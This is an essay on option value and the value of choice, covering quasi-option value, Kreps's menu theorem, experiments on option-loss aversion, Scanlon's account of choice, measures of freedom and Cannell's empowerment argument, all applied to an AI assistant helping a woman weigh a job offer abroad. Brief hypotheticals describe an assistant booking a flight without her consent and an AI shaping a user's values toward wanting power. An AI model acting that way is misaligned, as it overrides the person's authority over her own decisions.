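Suppose the post abroad is worth 100 to the woman if it suits her and −60 if it doesn't, compared with staying where she is. The two outcomes are equally likely. Waiting a week reduces the value of the outcome by 10, whatever she then decides.

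| What she does | Post suits her | Post doesn't suit her | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts now | 100 | −60 | 20 |
| Waits, learns nothing, accepts | 90 | −70 | 10 |
| Waits, learns which it is, then decides | 90 | −10 | 40 |

She should wait, since 40 is more than 20. The quasi-option value is 40 − 10 = 30, which equals the expected value of a 50 percent chance of avoiding a loss of 60. If waiting costs more than 30, she should accept now.

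Keeping an offer open can be worth more when the offer is worse. If an unsuitable post would cost her 120 instead of 60, accepting is worth −10 on average, so she would decline if she had to decide today. But the quasi-option value rises to 50, because waiting gives her a 50 percent chance of learning that the post she would have declined is worth 100.

A high quasi-option value doesn't by itself justify waiting. If a week's delay in the original example cost her 45, she would accept at once and gain nothing from next week's information. The quasi-option value would still be 30, because it is calculated as if she waits. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) showed that quasi-option value therefore differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. Traeger contrasts it with a measure from finance, the Dixit–Pindyck option value, which includes only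 the net gain from being able to wait. This gain is 20 when waiting costs 10, and zero when it costs 45.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, applied the idea to a mountainous area of Mexico where researchers had found a wild relative of corn that grows back every year. Breeders might use it to make corn cheaper to grow, but only if the area stayed wild. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25 percent chance that preserving the area would bring this benefit and a 90 percent chance that developing it would pay off. The expected future benefits were $0.76 billion from preservation and $3.11 billion from development. Even so, the quasi-option value was $328 million, so developing right away made sense only if the immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that. Many of the figures were hypothetical, but the example shows that an option can be worth paying for even if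 one will probably never use it.

### Conditions for waiting to pay off

The OECD lists three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. If the woman could try the post for a week and then return to her old job without losing anything, accepting would be reversible. Accepting now and leaving if the post didn't suit her would be worth about 50, so she would have no reason to wait.

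She must also be able to learn without taking the step. Fisher and Hanemann assume that what people find out about a piece of land doesn't depend on whether they develop it. This is reasonable if botanists are studying the plants there. But the woman may have to live abroad to find out whether she would be lonely there, in which case another week at home will teach her little.

The information must also be reliable enough to change her decision. Suppose she can ask a future colleague whether the post would suit her, and the colleague is right 75 percent of the time. The quasi-option value falls from 30 to 10, which just covers the cost of waiting. If the colleague is right only 60 percent of the time, it falls to zero, because the post would be worth 4 on average even after a discouraging answer, and she would take it whatever the colleague said.

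Finally, she has to use the extra week. If she is too anxious about the decision to make the call, the week costs her 10 and gains her nothing. An assistant that gets her the week should therefore probably help her arrange the call too.

### When waiting is irreversible too

In the wild-land example, waiting is the safe choice because the government can always build next year. A job offer may not last that long. Suppose the employer might give the post to someone else while the woman is deciding. Waiting is worth 50 if the offer is still open and nothing if it isn't, minus the cost of 10 either way. If the chance of losing the offer is 40 percent, waiting is worth 20 on average, the same as accepting now. If the chance is higher, she should accept now.

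It also isn't always clear which choice keeps more options open. Under one definition that Graham-Tomasi describes, a choice preserves more options than another if it leaves open every later choice that the other does, and possibly more. By this definition, not building preserves more options than building. But the definition doesn't rank the woman's two choices, because each closes off something the other leaves open. If she accepts on Friday, she gives up the other jobs she might have found, and if she lets the deadline pass, she gives up the post.

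Reiling and Anderson raise a similar difficulty about public projects. If people value the option of using a natural area, they may also value the option of using whatever a project would produce there. Accepting the post could likewise give the woman a new language and contacts that lead to other jobs. An assistant that treats acceptance only as a loss of options would miss these new options.

### Why a count of options is not enough

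These calculations all need a value for each outcome, which a count of options doesn't supply. If the woman can reliably bring about either of two outcomes, accepting or declining, she has 1 bit of empowerment whether the stakes are 100 and −60 or 1 and −0.6. An assistant that only counts her options can't distinguish the two cases, but in the second the quasi-option value is only 0.3, so she shouldn't pay 10 to wait. Penalties for irreversible change have a similar gap, which their designers fill by choosing the penalty's weight.

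A goal-inference assistant does have values to work with, so it can calculate when to check with the woman before accepting the post. It estimates an 85 percent chance that she wants the post, and accepting is worth 100 if she does and −60 if she doesn't, so accepting without asking is worth 76 on average. Asking first is worth 85 minus the burden of interrupting her, so the assistant should ask if that burden is below 9. But if it is overconfident and the true chance is 50 percent, it should ask whenever the burden is below 30, so it would ask too rarely.

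### Kreps's theorem

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, took a different approach and started from a person's preferences between menus. She chooses a menu today and will pick one item from it later. Apart from requiring that she can rank all the menus consistently, the theorem has two axioms:

- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu that it contains.
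- If adding certain items to a menu gains her nothing, adding them to a larger menu that contains it gains her nothing either.

Kreps proved that if the number of possible items is finite, anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms ranks menus as if she were using the formula

V(M) = Σ max U(x, s)

The formula sums over states s, each a set of tastes she might have when she picks. For each state, it takes the item x on menu M with the highest value U.

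The job offer fits this formula if U includes the probability of each state. U is 50 for accepting in the state where the job suits her, −30 for accepting in the state where it doesn't, and 0 for declining in either. A menu with only "accept" is worth 20, and one with only "decline" is worth 0. A menu with both is worth 50, because she can accept in one state and decline in the other. If she already knew her future tastes, a menu would be worth as much as its best item.

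Now suppose the employer also offers a shorter contract, worth 70 if the work suits her and −20 if it doesn't. If she had to accept something today, this would be the best choice, with an average of 25. But it adds nothing if she can keep both "accept" and "decline" open, because "accept" is better if the work suits her and "decline" is better if it doesn't. An option can therefore be the right one to take today and still not be worth keeping for later.

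Adding options never makes a menu worse in this model, because the highest value in a list can't fall when the list gets longer. But Kreps assumed this in the first axiom, so the theorem is not evidence that more options are good for people. In the formula, the person finds the best item without effort or mistakes, and nothing on the menu tempts her into a choice she would regret. Heitzig and Potham include mistakes in their calculations, which is why menus of about six options come out best.

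Even a complete record of the menus a person prefers would also not show how likely she is to have each future taste, such as wanting the post. The formula gives the same result if one taste is half as likely and she would feel twice as strongly about everything when she had it.

### People pay to keep options they don't need

If people were good at judging when an option is worth its cost, an assistant could follow their lead. *Keeping Doors Open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004) tested this judgment with a computer game. Players had 100 clicks and three doors, each leading to a room. A click inside a room paid money, and a click on another door moved the player there but paid nothing. All three rooms paid an average of 3 cents per click, so the best strategy was to choose one and stay, but the players didn't know the averages.

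For some of the 157 players, the doors stayed available throughout. For the others, a door shrank whenever they clicked elsewhere and disappeared for good after 15 such clicks. Clicking a shrinking door restored it to full size. Players whose doors could disappear switched rooms 16.70 times on average and earned 14 percent less than they would have by staying in one room. Players whose doors stayed available switched 7.47 times and earned 8 percent less.

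Some of that switching was sensible, because players had to find out what the rooms paid. In a second experiment, Shin and Ariely told some players that all the rooms had the same average payout. This reduced switching overall, but the threat of losing a door had about the same effect. The effect also persisted in a third experiment, in which some players paid a 3-cent fine for each switch.

In the last experiment, some players could bring back a vanished door at no extra charge, so they lost no flexibility by letting it go. They still switched 10.38 times on average, compared with 12.76 when vanished doors were gone for good and 6.06 when doors never vanished. Shin and Ariely conclude that people were mainly avoiding the experience of loss, not protecting future choices. The experiment divided 91 players among five versions of the game, which was too few to rule out that flexibility mattered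 somewhat.

*When to Walk Away* (Ejova, Navarro and Perfors, 2009) replicated the basic effect with 32 players and nine doors, but found that it depends on the situation. When unused doors could vanish, players tended to keep four to six doors if all paid the same on average, but only one to three if some paid clearly better. People may therefore hold on to options mainly when they can't tell which are best.

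Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (*Foraging for Alternatives*, 2014) had 63 students play slot machines in simulated casinos. When students expected a machine's payouts to stay the same, they switched 8.9 times on average if rooms could close and 5.5 times if rooms stayed open. The threat of closure had a larger effect when a rumor led students to believe that a machine would pay less the longer they used it. Falling payouts would be a good reason to keep alternatives, but the researchers had invented the rumor and the payouts didn't fall.

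The largest of these studies, *Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task* (Navarro, Tran and Baz, 2018), had 400 people in one experiment and 300 in another. Players chose repeatedly among six options. When the options' average payouts stayed fixed and none could vanish, players in the first experiment chose one of the best two 96 percent of the time by the end of a game. This fell to 82 percent when neglected options could vanish. At the end of those games, players typically still had three or four options, whereas a computer model that had closely matched people's choices when no options could vanish kept only one or two.

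Players let more options go as they gained experience, but never as many as the model did. Navarro and colleagues suggest that keeping extra options might be a reasonable hedge for people who know they can't plan far ahead. The games also took minutes and involved small sums, so they are weak evidence about how people treat a two-year job. But they suggest that a user's wish to keep an option open is an unreliable sign that doing so is worthwhile, especially just before a deadline. An assistant that reminds the woman on Thursday that the offer is about to lapse could make the job seem more attractive than it did on Wednesday. It could also ask her what she might still find out that would change her answer.

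## Why people value having a choice

Shin and Ariely's players lost money by keeping doors available that they didn't need. But a person can also have good reasons to want to make a decision herself, even if someone else would make it just as well. In *The Significance of Choice*, Scanlon (1986) describes three kinds of value that a choice can have for the person who has it: instrumental, demonstrative and symbolic. He allows that they overlap and that there may be others.

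### Getting a better result

A choice has *instrumental* value if choosing for yourself makes a good result more likely. Scanlon usually wants to order his own food in a restaurant because he knows what he likes. This reason is weaker when he is drunk or wants to show off his French. It also depends on who else could order. At an exotic restaurant with sophisticated friends, he may get a better meal if one of them orders for him.

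Choosing your own career usually has a lot of instrumental value, because you know things about yourself that nobody else does. Voting in a national election has very little, because one ballot almost never decides the result. A gift often turns out best when the recipient chooses it.

An assistant can protect this kind of value just by getting good results, no matter who makes the decision. As assistants get better at predicting what people will like, this value will give people less reason to choose for themselves. If people had no other reason to choose, a good enough goal-inference assistant could make all their decisions.

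### Making the result one's own

A choice has *demonstrative* value when its result reflects the person's own feelings, taste or skill. On his wedding anniversary, Scanlon wants to choose his wife's present himself, although she would make a better choice. The present means more if it shows that he thought about her. He also wants to write his own lectures, even if a talented graduate student could write better ones, and he feels more strongly still about choosing his own career. A voter who knows that her ballot won't change the result may still want it to express her convictions.

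People sometimes would rather not have a result reflect on them. If a friend and a stranger are competing for a job, Scanlon might want someone else to decide, so that the outcome doesn't reveal how he weighed merit against loyalty.

To protect a person's authorship, an assistant has to leave her the part of the decision that expresses something about her. It could remind her of an anniversary and check which shops are open, but let her pick the present. This is also a reason to prefer Du and colleagues' robot that clears the hallway over one that carries the person. But the assistant needs to know which decisions matter to her in this way, and that depends partly on her wishes.

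### Being treated as someone who decides

People normally decide some matters for themselves unless they are not competent to do so. Having a choice in these matters has *symbolic* value, because not having it marks a person as inferior. Scanlon might order his own dinner, and eat a worse one, to avoid publicly admitting how little he knows about food. A grown man may feel embarrassed that his mother still buys the presents he gives, even if they are good. A family that picks a woman's career treats her like a child, however well they pick. A country that lets only men vote insults all its women, including those who would not have voted.

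*The Value of Choice*, by Tom Walker, applies this idea to health care. *The concise argument*, an editorial about the paper, explains that on this account being offered the choice is what matters, whether or not you take it up. A patient may tell her doctor to pick between two similar antibiotics and still be glad that the doctor asked.

An assistant can therefore often protect a person's standing by asking one question. Overriding her for her own good is harder to justify. According to Scanlon, a law that does this is likely to seem acceptable when the choice often leads to serious loss, people tend to choose badly in those circumstances, they lose little chance to express themselves, and the mistake is so common that the law doesn't treat any particular group as inferior. A personalized assistant may fail the last condition. Delaying every user's late-night emails by an hour singles nobody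 out, but an assistant that delays only the emails of users it considers impulsive passes judgment on each of them.

### Booking a flight without asking

Suppose the woman with the job offer wants to visit the city before she decides. Her assistant finds a cheap direct flight and books it without asking. She would have picked the same flight herself after an hour of searching, so the result is as good as it could be and she has saved an hour.

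But she had thought of booking that flight as her first real step toward leaving, and the assistant has taken that step for her. It has also spent her money and filled her weekend as if it didn't need her agreement. If she can cancel for a full refund, she can still reach every outcome she could before. Her empowerment hasn't fallen, and the assistant hasn't obstructed any of her goals, so neither test detects the loss.

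If she had told the assistant last month to book whatever was best, the same booking would have been fine, because she would have decided to delegate. Many people would gladly give that instruction for flights but not for anniversary presents. Scanlon notes that people also differ in how much they value being able to decide whether to have a choice.

### Freedom apart from particular options

Scanlon's examples are about particular choices. The political philosopher Ian Carter argues that freedom also has *non-specific* value, which doesn't depend on which things a person is free to do. *Do we have too much choice?* (Schmidt, 2025) quotes Carter's comparison with money, which people value both for buying particular things, such as a bar of chocolate or the latest Mozart recording, and for getting whatever they will turn out to want. Schmidt adds that people typically underestimate how much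 they will change, so they have more reason than they think to keep future choices open.

Carter (2021) argues in *Grounding Equal Freedom* that if freedom is valuable in this way, we have to measure how much of it a person has without considering how good her options are. A measure based on how good the options are would reflect only their value, so we would no longer need to talk about overall freedom. His argument is close to a philosophical defense of empowerment, which also ignores the worth of outcomes.

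*The importance of liberty is not in its value* objects that freedom makes valuable actions possible but adds no value of its own. On this view, if the woman loses the chance to take the post, she loses only whatever good it would have done her.

Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that freedom of choice can't be valuable for its own sake, because plausible principles about its value contradict each other. His example of insurance shows how:

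1. One government makes everyone buy insurance, and another gives everyone free insurance that they can't refuse. Neither offers any choice, so neither offers more valuable freedom than the other.
2. A third government lets people buy insurance or go without. Reasonable people can prefer either, so this freedom is worth more than having to buy.
3. A fourth government adds free insurance to those two options. Extra options can't make freedom less valuable, so this is also worth more than having to buy.
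4. But any rational person would take the free insurance, and adding clearly worse options doesn't make freedom more valuable. The fourth government's menu is therefore worth no more, as freedom, than free insurance that people can't refuse.
5. It follows that the unrefusable free insurance offers more valuable freedom than having to buy, which contradicts the first step.

Someone who agrees with Carter could reject the fourth step and say that even clearly worse options add to the value of a person's freedom. But this would imply that an assistant gives a woman something of value when it finds her ten jobs worse than her own. Even if Gustafsson is right, freedom can still be useful in the way that money is.

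### An adequate range or the largest

Thomas Hurka defends having options as part of autonomy, which means leading your life on your own terms. Steven Wall's *Autonomy and Options* quotes Hurka's argument that a choice realizes one option and blocks others. A woman who accepts a job when she has another good offer determines what she doesn't do as well as what she does. If that job was the only one she could get, she has turned down much less.

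Wall describes someone who believes she has several options, thinks them over and picks the best, but the one she picked was the only one available. If she found out, she would judge that her choice had lacked something. He also imagines a person who always gets what she would have chosen, because she would have chosen it, but who has no control over whether she gets it. An assistant that inferred her goals perfectly and never asked her anything would give her that life. Wall thinks her life lacks something, even if she is satisfied with it.

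Joseph Raz held that autonomy requires an *adequate range* of options, not as many as possible, and that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of something worthwhile. He imagined a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food and water to survive. The man can make plenty of trivial decisions, but none that would shape his life. For Raz, an adequate range lets people use, throughout their lives, all the capacities that humans have an innate drive to use, such as those for movement, imagination and affection. It also lets them leave any of these capacities undeveloped. By this standard, adding one more job listing to a list of forty-nine would make little difference.

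Wall objects that an adequate range of options may not be the best one, since an extra option that interests a person can still be good for her. He also points out that people need particular options because of commitments they have already made. For example, a man who has organized his life around a family farm may not have an adequate range if he loses it, even if he could take many other jobs. An assistant that counted those jobs would miss this, and to protect the farm it would have to know what he has built his life around.

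According to course notes from Pomona College, Gerald Dworkin's main thesis is that more choice is not always better, because some added options can leave people worse off even if they don't take them. He was responding to the usual argument that an extra option can't hurt you because you can ignore it. Schmidt defends expanding choice well beyond what rich countries now offer, but as a goal for whole societies, where people can also learn from each other's experiments. That goal is compatible with Dworkin's point about individual cases, which matters for an assistant because it has to decide what to offer one person at a time.

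### What people pay to keep a decision

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measured how much people value making a decision themselves, apart from what it earns them. In the laboratory experiment, one member of each pair, the principal, had the right to choose a project and how much effort to put into it. More effort made success more likely. The principal could instead let the other person decide, and had to state the minimum effort they would require from that person. The principal should find keeping the decision and handing it over equally attractive at exactly that minimum.

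Each of these alternatives amounts to a gamble with known chances and payoffs. Later in the experiment, the principals put a price on the same gambles without decision rights attached. If control had no value in itself, they would have priced the two gambles equally. On average, they priced the gamble from handing over the decision 16.7 percent higher than the one from keeping it. At that rate, someone who could get a gamble worth $10 by keeping control would give up control only for a gamble worth about $11.67.

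Owens, Grossman and Fackler found a similar premium in *The Control Premium* (2014). Participants could bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Judging by their own estimates of who would get it right, they should have bet on themselves 56.4 percent of the time, but they did so 64.9 percent. Overconfidence can't explain the difference, because the 56.4 percent figure is based on the participants' own estimates.

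Teams that agree easily place a much smaller premium on the right to decide than individuals do, often close to zero, while teams that argue place a very high premium on it.

These payments show that people want control, but not every theory of well-being implies that getting what they want is good for them. On a simple desire theory, the control they paid for would count as a benefit, whereas a hedonist would ask whether they enjoyed themselves more because of it. Scanlon also distinguishes the value a person places on a choice from the value she should place on it, given what she cares about and how well she is likely to choose.

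The 16.7 percent premium may not carry over to other decisions. People express almost nothing about themselves by choosing an abstract project in a laboratory. They might pay a much larger premium to choose their own career, and nothing to choose their own flight.

People may also pay mainly to keep someone else from deciding for them. In *Freedom, Power, and Interference*, Neri and Rommeswinkel designed an experiment to separate this motive from the wish to decide and the wish to have power over others, and found that dislike of interference mattered more than either. The other party in these experiments was a person, and people may feel differently about interference from a machine.

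### Handing decisions to machines

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well students would do on a test, and offered them an imperfect statistical model. People were much more willing to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the allowed adjustment made little difference. A small amount of control may therefore be enough to make people comfortable with an assistant, even if it has little effect on the result. A designer could exploit this by offering a trivial adjustment to win people's acceptance while the system makes all the important decisions.

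Some people delegate because they don't want to be responsible for the result. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid participants more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead give a machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, without having to tell it to lie, only 12 to 16 percent stayed honest. Like Scanlon with his friend and the stranger, they may have preferred that the outcome not reflect on them so directly.

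### Differences between cultures

How much people mind when someone else chooses for them also depends on their culture and on who chooses. Iyengar and Lepper (1999), in *Rethinking the Value of Choice*, gave American schoolchildren activities such as word puzzles. Some children chose for themselves, while others learned that someone else had chosen for them. Anglo American children were most motivated when they chose for themselves, and Asian American children when they believed that someone they trusted, such as their mother, had chosen for them.

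The choices were minor and the participants were young, so this is weak evidence about how adults in different countries would want an assistant to handle a job offer. But it is a reason not to assume that everyone feels slighted when someone else decides for them. The woman might resent an assistant that booked her flight unasked, but be delighted if her mother did it.

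## Whether more options is a neutral aim among theories of well-being

Supporters of empowerment can also argue for options without relying on how much people want control. They can claim that options are theory-neutral. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whatever makes a life go well, a larger menu contains an option at least as good as the best one on the smaller menu.
2. The person will tend to pick that option.
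3. The extra options cost her nothing.
4. So a larger menu leaves her at least as well off, whichever theory of well-being is correct.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, reviews how economists compare sets of options. He notes that the usual case for larger sets assumes that the added options have some value and that the extra effort of deciding doesn't outweigh the benefits.

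### Where the theories disagree

The first premise assumes that an outcome is worth the same whatever else was available. This assumption is easy to miss because a larger set of options seems to contain everything the smaller one did. Suppose the woman with the job offer would have stayed contentedly near her parents if her assistant had never found the post abroad. The assistant does find it, and she stays anyway, but now spends her evenings wondering about the other life. Staying contentedly is no longer one of her options. A hedonist would say that the offer harmed her. A desire theorist might agree, because she now has a strong desire that she will never fulfill. An objective-list theorist who counts devotion to one's family as a good could say that her life has improved, because she has now given something up for her parents.

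Whether a person will pick the best option depends on what "best" means. On a simple desire theory she nearly always will, because people mostly pick what they most want. Hedonists and objective-list theorists can be less sure that she will. Suppose an assistant adds a stream of funny videos to the evenings of a man who has been learning the cello. He enjoys the videos more than practicing, gives up the cello and never regrets it. Hedonism and the simple desire theory imply that he is better off, while an objective list that includes developing one's abilities implies that he is worse off. On a global desire theory, the answer depends on whether he had wanted to be someone who plays.

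On every theory, adding a bad option can also harm a person who might end up with it by mistake. Foster points out that a menu's value depends on who or what chooses from it, and imagines leaving the choice to chance or to a mortal enemy. Suppose we add an option worth 20 to a menu with options worth 80 and 70. If the person always picks the best option, the menu is still worth 80. If chance picks, its average value falls from 75 to about 57, and if an enemy picks, its value falls from 70 to 20. Most people choose far better than chance, but anyone who sometimes makes mistakes can be worse off with the third option.

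The third premise is doubtful because choosing takes time and effort, and the theories disagree about when that makes someone worse off. Suppose the assistant finds forty openings, and the woman spends a tedious weekend comparing them before she takes the post she would have taken anyway. A hedonist would count the weekend as a loss. A desire theorist would count it as a gain if the woman had wanted to be thorough. Objective-list theorists could disagree among themselves, since one list might include careful deliberation and another might include time with friends.

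### Ranking menus by counting

Many added options are harmless on all these theories. Even if all of them were, an assistant would still have to choose which ones to add. It might have time to get the woman an extension on the post abroad or to find her three openings near home, but not both. Neither set of options contains the other, so the argument for neutrality doesn't apply. The obvious way to compare the sets without favoring one of the theories is to count the options in each.

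Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible axioms leave no alternative to counting:

- Any two menus with only one option each offer equal freedom.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared one from both, doesn't change which menu offers more freedom.

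For small menus, the proof takes a few steps and uses four options, a, b, c and d. The menus {a} and {c} tie because each has one option. Adding b to both preserves the tie, so {a, b} ties with {b, c}. Likewise, {b} and {d} tie, and adding c to both makes {b, c} tie with {c, d}. So {a, b} ties with {c, d}, whatever the four options are. Since {a, b} offers more freedom than {a}, adding c to both means that {a, b, c} offers more than {a, c}. Repeating these steps ranks all menus by size.

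Foster weakened the axioms to find out which one matters most. If adding a second option never reduces freedom but need not increase it, the only alternative to counting options is to treat all menus as equal. If adding the same option to two menus can also turn a difference in freedom into a tie, a rule can also count options up to some number and ignore the rest, which is a little like Raz's adequate range. All these rules ignore how good the options are because they keep the axiom that one-option menus offer equal freedom.

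The economist Amartya Sen objected to counting options without considering their quality. In an example that Foster bases on Sen's, one menu has three options that are great, terrific and wonderful, and another has three that are bad, awful and dismal. A count ranks the menus as equal, and so does empowerment, at 1.58 bits each. Sen proposed instead that one menu offers at least as much freedom as another if each option on the second can be paired with its own option on the first that is at least as good. This rule ranks the menu of good options higher, but an assistant could use it only if it knew which options were good.

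Many people seem to count options when they judge freedom, but not when they judge what is best overall. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare the hospitals that two men could choose from under their insurance plans. When asked who had more freedom, 68 percent gave answers that best fit a rule based mainly on the number of hospitals, but only 16 percent did when asked who had the better plan, all things considered.

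In one comparison, two men had plans that let them use the same two good hospitals, and one man's plan also let him use a terrible hospital. Fifty-five percent of respondents said the terrible hospital gave him more freedom, but only 25 percent said it made his plan better, and 28 percent said it made his plan worse. Ferreira and colleagues suggest the last group may have worried that he would choose the terrible hospital by mistake.

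The survey also has a result that favors options. Respondents often thought that one menu offered more freedom even though its best hospital was no better than the other menu's best. In about half of these cases, they also judged the freer menu better overall, and 85 percent of the respondents who faced such a case made that judgment at least once. Many people seem to value freedom for its own sake, at least for others, when the menus are small and hypothetical and they give up nothing themselves. But a designer who builds an assistant on the belief that freedom is good for its own sake has put freedom on an objective list, and a hedonist could still reject that belief.

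### What counts as one option

Anyone counting options also has to decide when two are different enough to count separately. Under Pattanaik and Xu's axioms, a menu containing only the post abroad ties with one containing only the woman's present job. If the same post abroad with a start date one day later is added to both menus, they still tie, although the first now offers two versions of one job and the second offers a real choice. Pattanaik and Xu saw this kind of case as a reason to give up the axiom that adding the same option to two menus leaves their ranking unchanged.

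An assistant that computes empowerment has the same problem, as in the thermostat example. Suppose it can get the woman either eight accounting jobs in her own city, or one accounting job there and one teaching job abroad. If its records identify jobs by employer, the eight jobs give her 3 bits of empowerment and the pair gives her 1. If they identify jobs by city, the eight jobs give her 0 bits and the pair still gives her 1. Whoever chose the database fields has therefore decided which kind of help she gets, probably without meaning to, though if a neural network learned the description from data, nobody may have made that decision.

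The economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe proposed a measure of diversity that makes the decision explicit. One lists the attributes that matter, gives each a weight, and adds up the weights of all the attributes that at least one option has. If each city and each kind of work has a weight of 1, and each employer a weight of 0.1, the eight accounting jobs score 2.8 (one city, one kind of work and eight employers) and the other two jobs score 4.2. If each employer has a weight of 1 instead, the eight accounting jobs score 10 and the other two score 6. The measure handles near-duplicates well once someone has chosen the weights. But a hedonist would choose attributes that affect how much she enjoys her life, while an objective-list theorist might choose ones that affect what she learns.

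People may not care much about how varied the options are when they judge freedom. In the hospital survey, 73 percent said that adding a hospital very similar to the existing ones gave a man more freedom, and 75 percent said so when the added hospital was clearly different.

Ian Carter, who argued that freedom has value apart from the value of particular options, proposed measuring it physically, by how much action is available to a person in terms such as space and time. Splitting an action into smaller parts doesn't change the total. Similarly, splitting every square on a grid equally doesn't change the difference between two people's empowerment. A person who can reach 20 squares has 1 bit more empowerment than a person who can reach 10, and the difference is still 1 bit if a designer divides every square into four. The division can change the comparison only when a designer divides some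 outcomes more finely than others.

However, physical size is a poor guide to what matters to people. A person has more freedom of movement in an empty warehouse than in a small library. The measure requires no judgment about what is worth doing, but an assistant that used it to decide how to help would treat room to move as more important than access to books.

### Giving every goal the same weight

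Another approach compares how well menus would serve the different preferences a person might have. Foster defines one menu as having at least as much *effective freedom* as another if, for every preference the person might turn out to have, its best option is at least as good as the other's. In his example, Kamala is a fan of Bollywood films who wants dancing on some nights and fighting on others. A menu with the film that has the most dancing and the film that has the most fighting gives her more effective freedom than a menu of two films with some of each, because it includes the film she most wants to watch on any night.

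This works because Kamala has only two possible moods. If a person might rank the options in any order, we can conclude only that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu drawn from it. An assistant choosing between the extension and the three openings near home could not tell which is better.

To get one, it could follow the economist Kenneth Arrow and give each possible preference a probability. As Foster notes, making those probabilities equal can lead back to counting options, though it might seem neutral. Suppose there are nine possible jobs and every ranking of them is equally likely, with 9 points for the woman's favorite and 1 for her least favorite. The best job on a menu is then worth 5 points on average for a menu of one job, 6.67 for two and 7.5 for three, whichever jobs they are. Three dismal jobs again tie with three wonderful ones, this time because the assistant assumes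 that she is as likely to prefer the dismal ones.

Giving every goal equal weight is a substantive view about what people want, and a false one. The result also depends on how the designer lists the goals. If the list has "work abroad", "stay near my parents" and "start a business", working abroad gets a third of the weight. If the designer replaces "work abroad" with twenty separate cities, those cities together get 91 percent. Myers and colleagues assume an even spread of goals in their guarantee about reward, and that assumption is no more neutral.

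The assistant could instead give more weight to what people tend to want, but it would then be inferring goals again, for a population rather than a person. This would disadvantage people with unusual goals. If one person in a thousand wants to live as a hermit, an assistant with these weights would readily trade away the hermit's cabin for something more popular.

One could also apply effective freedom to theories of well-being, by requiring every theory to rank one menu's best option at least as high as the other's. But Kamala knows what she is in the mood for when she picks a film, whereas the woman won't know by Friday whether hedonism is true. The table adapts another of Foster's examples, taken from Sen, to her decision.

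| Option | Value if hedonism is true | Value if an objective list is true | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the post | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| Stay | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Try the post for three months | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Like the shorter contract in the Kreps example, the trial would add nothing if she could learn which theory was true before choosing. She can't, so the trial may be the most useful option for the assistant to arrange, because it is the only one that does no harm on either theory.

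Sen has a stricter ranking for choices people make before the uncertainty is resolved. One menu is at least as good as another only if it has a single option that is at least as good, by every standard, as everything on the other menu. In the table, no option is best on both theories, so we can't even conclude from this ranking that adding the trial improves her menu.

### Cannell's case for power as a shared long-run aim

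*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) gives the strongest defense of options as a common aim. Cannell argues that over a long enough period, almost any goal first requires staying alive and healthy, learning, making allies and gaining wealth. He concludes that an AI can help people by making them more powerful, without a detailed model of their values. He adds that the values that differ most from this aim are the most likely to change, so an AI that fixed them in place today could do lasting damage.

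Cannell also states the claim mathematically. Suppose a person's values give each future moment a score V, and the moment's weight is multiplied by β, a number below 1, for each step into the future. Cannell claims that as β approaches 1, meaning that the person becomes very patient, the plan that maximizes her total power approaches the plan that maximizes her total V, for a wide range of values. He relies on earlier research for this claim and doesn't prove it.

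Cannell concedes that the claim fails in the short term, which is why the title includes "almost". Someone who spends $100 on a good meal gives up a little power for pleasure, and an AI that optimized only for her empowerment would always favor saving the money. He would therefore have the AI also learn people's short-term wants, which he expects to be much easier to model than their long-term ones. He also thinks many apparent losses of power are exchanges of one kind of power for another, as when someone spends money on an evening with friends and gains closer friendships.

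Patience makes the problem of the meal worse. If savings grow by 5 percent a year after inflation, $100 will buy about eleven such meals in fifty years, and by the same reasoning the saver should then wait another fifty. Early in life, a person who wants power and a person who wants good meals may both save, but later the second will start spending the savings on meals. Cannell's argument therefore supports power as a means, and it works best for the years when people are still preparing to do what they care about.

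In a reply to Cannell's essay, Charlie Steiner compared changing values to water running downhill. Some water stops in a nearby pond, and some joins a river and reaches the ocean. He objected to the ocean because "too many rivers all lead to it". If an AI gradually persuaded everyone to want power as an end in itself, a kind person and a sadist would end up with the same goal, and both would lose the aims for which they had originally wanted power.

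Cannell answered that an AI trying to empower someone has no reason to change her long-term goals and would give her power over the AI itself, though he allowed that it might have a reason to make her more patient. Another commenter compared an AI that spends Monday earning money for a person with one that spends Monday making her want power more, and asked how the formula would distinguish them if she is equally powerful from Tuesday on. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people would find it more effective to earn the money itself. That makes the manipulation less likely, but only while earning the money is more efficient, and by the formula both Mondays would still be equally good for her.

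The disagreement is sharpest over the end of life. The commenter JenniferRM imagined a person who, after 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems, decides she has had enough and wants to die. Cannell agreed that an AI that aimed only to empower her would never choose this. He saw that as a point in the AI's favor, because he expects an AI that fully understood human values to prevent suicide too, mostly by removing the suffering that leads to it. Another commenter answered that several countries allow euthanasia and that it is sometimes the right choice. A hedonist could agree if the rest of the person's life would contain only pain that nobody could relieve. Whoever is right, the AI would take a side on one of the most contested questions about what is good for people.

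### Smaller roles for options

A designer who makes options an assistant's only aim has to decide what counts as an option, how much weight each goal gets, and when people may use up their options. Each decision favors some views of a good life over others, even if the assistant knows nothing about its user.

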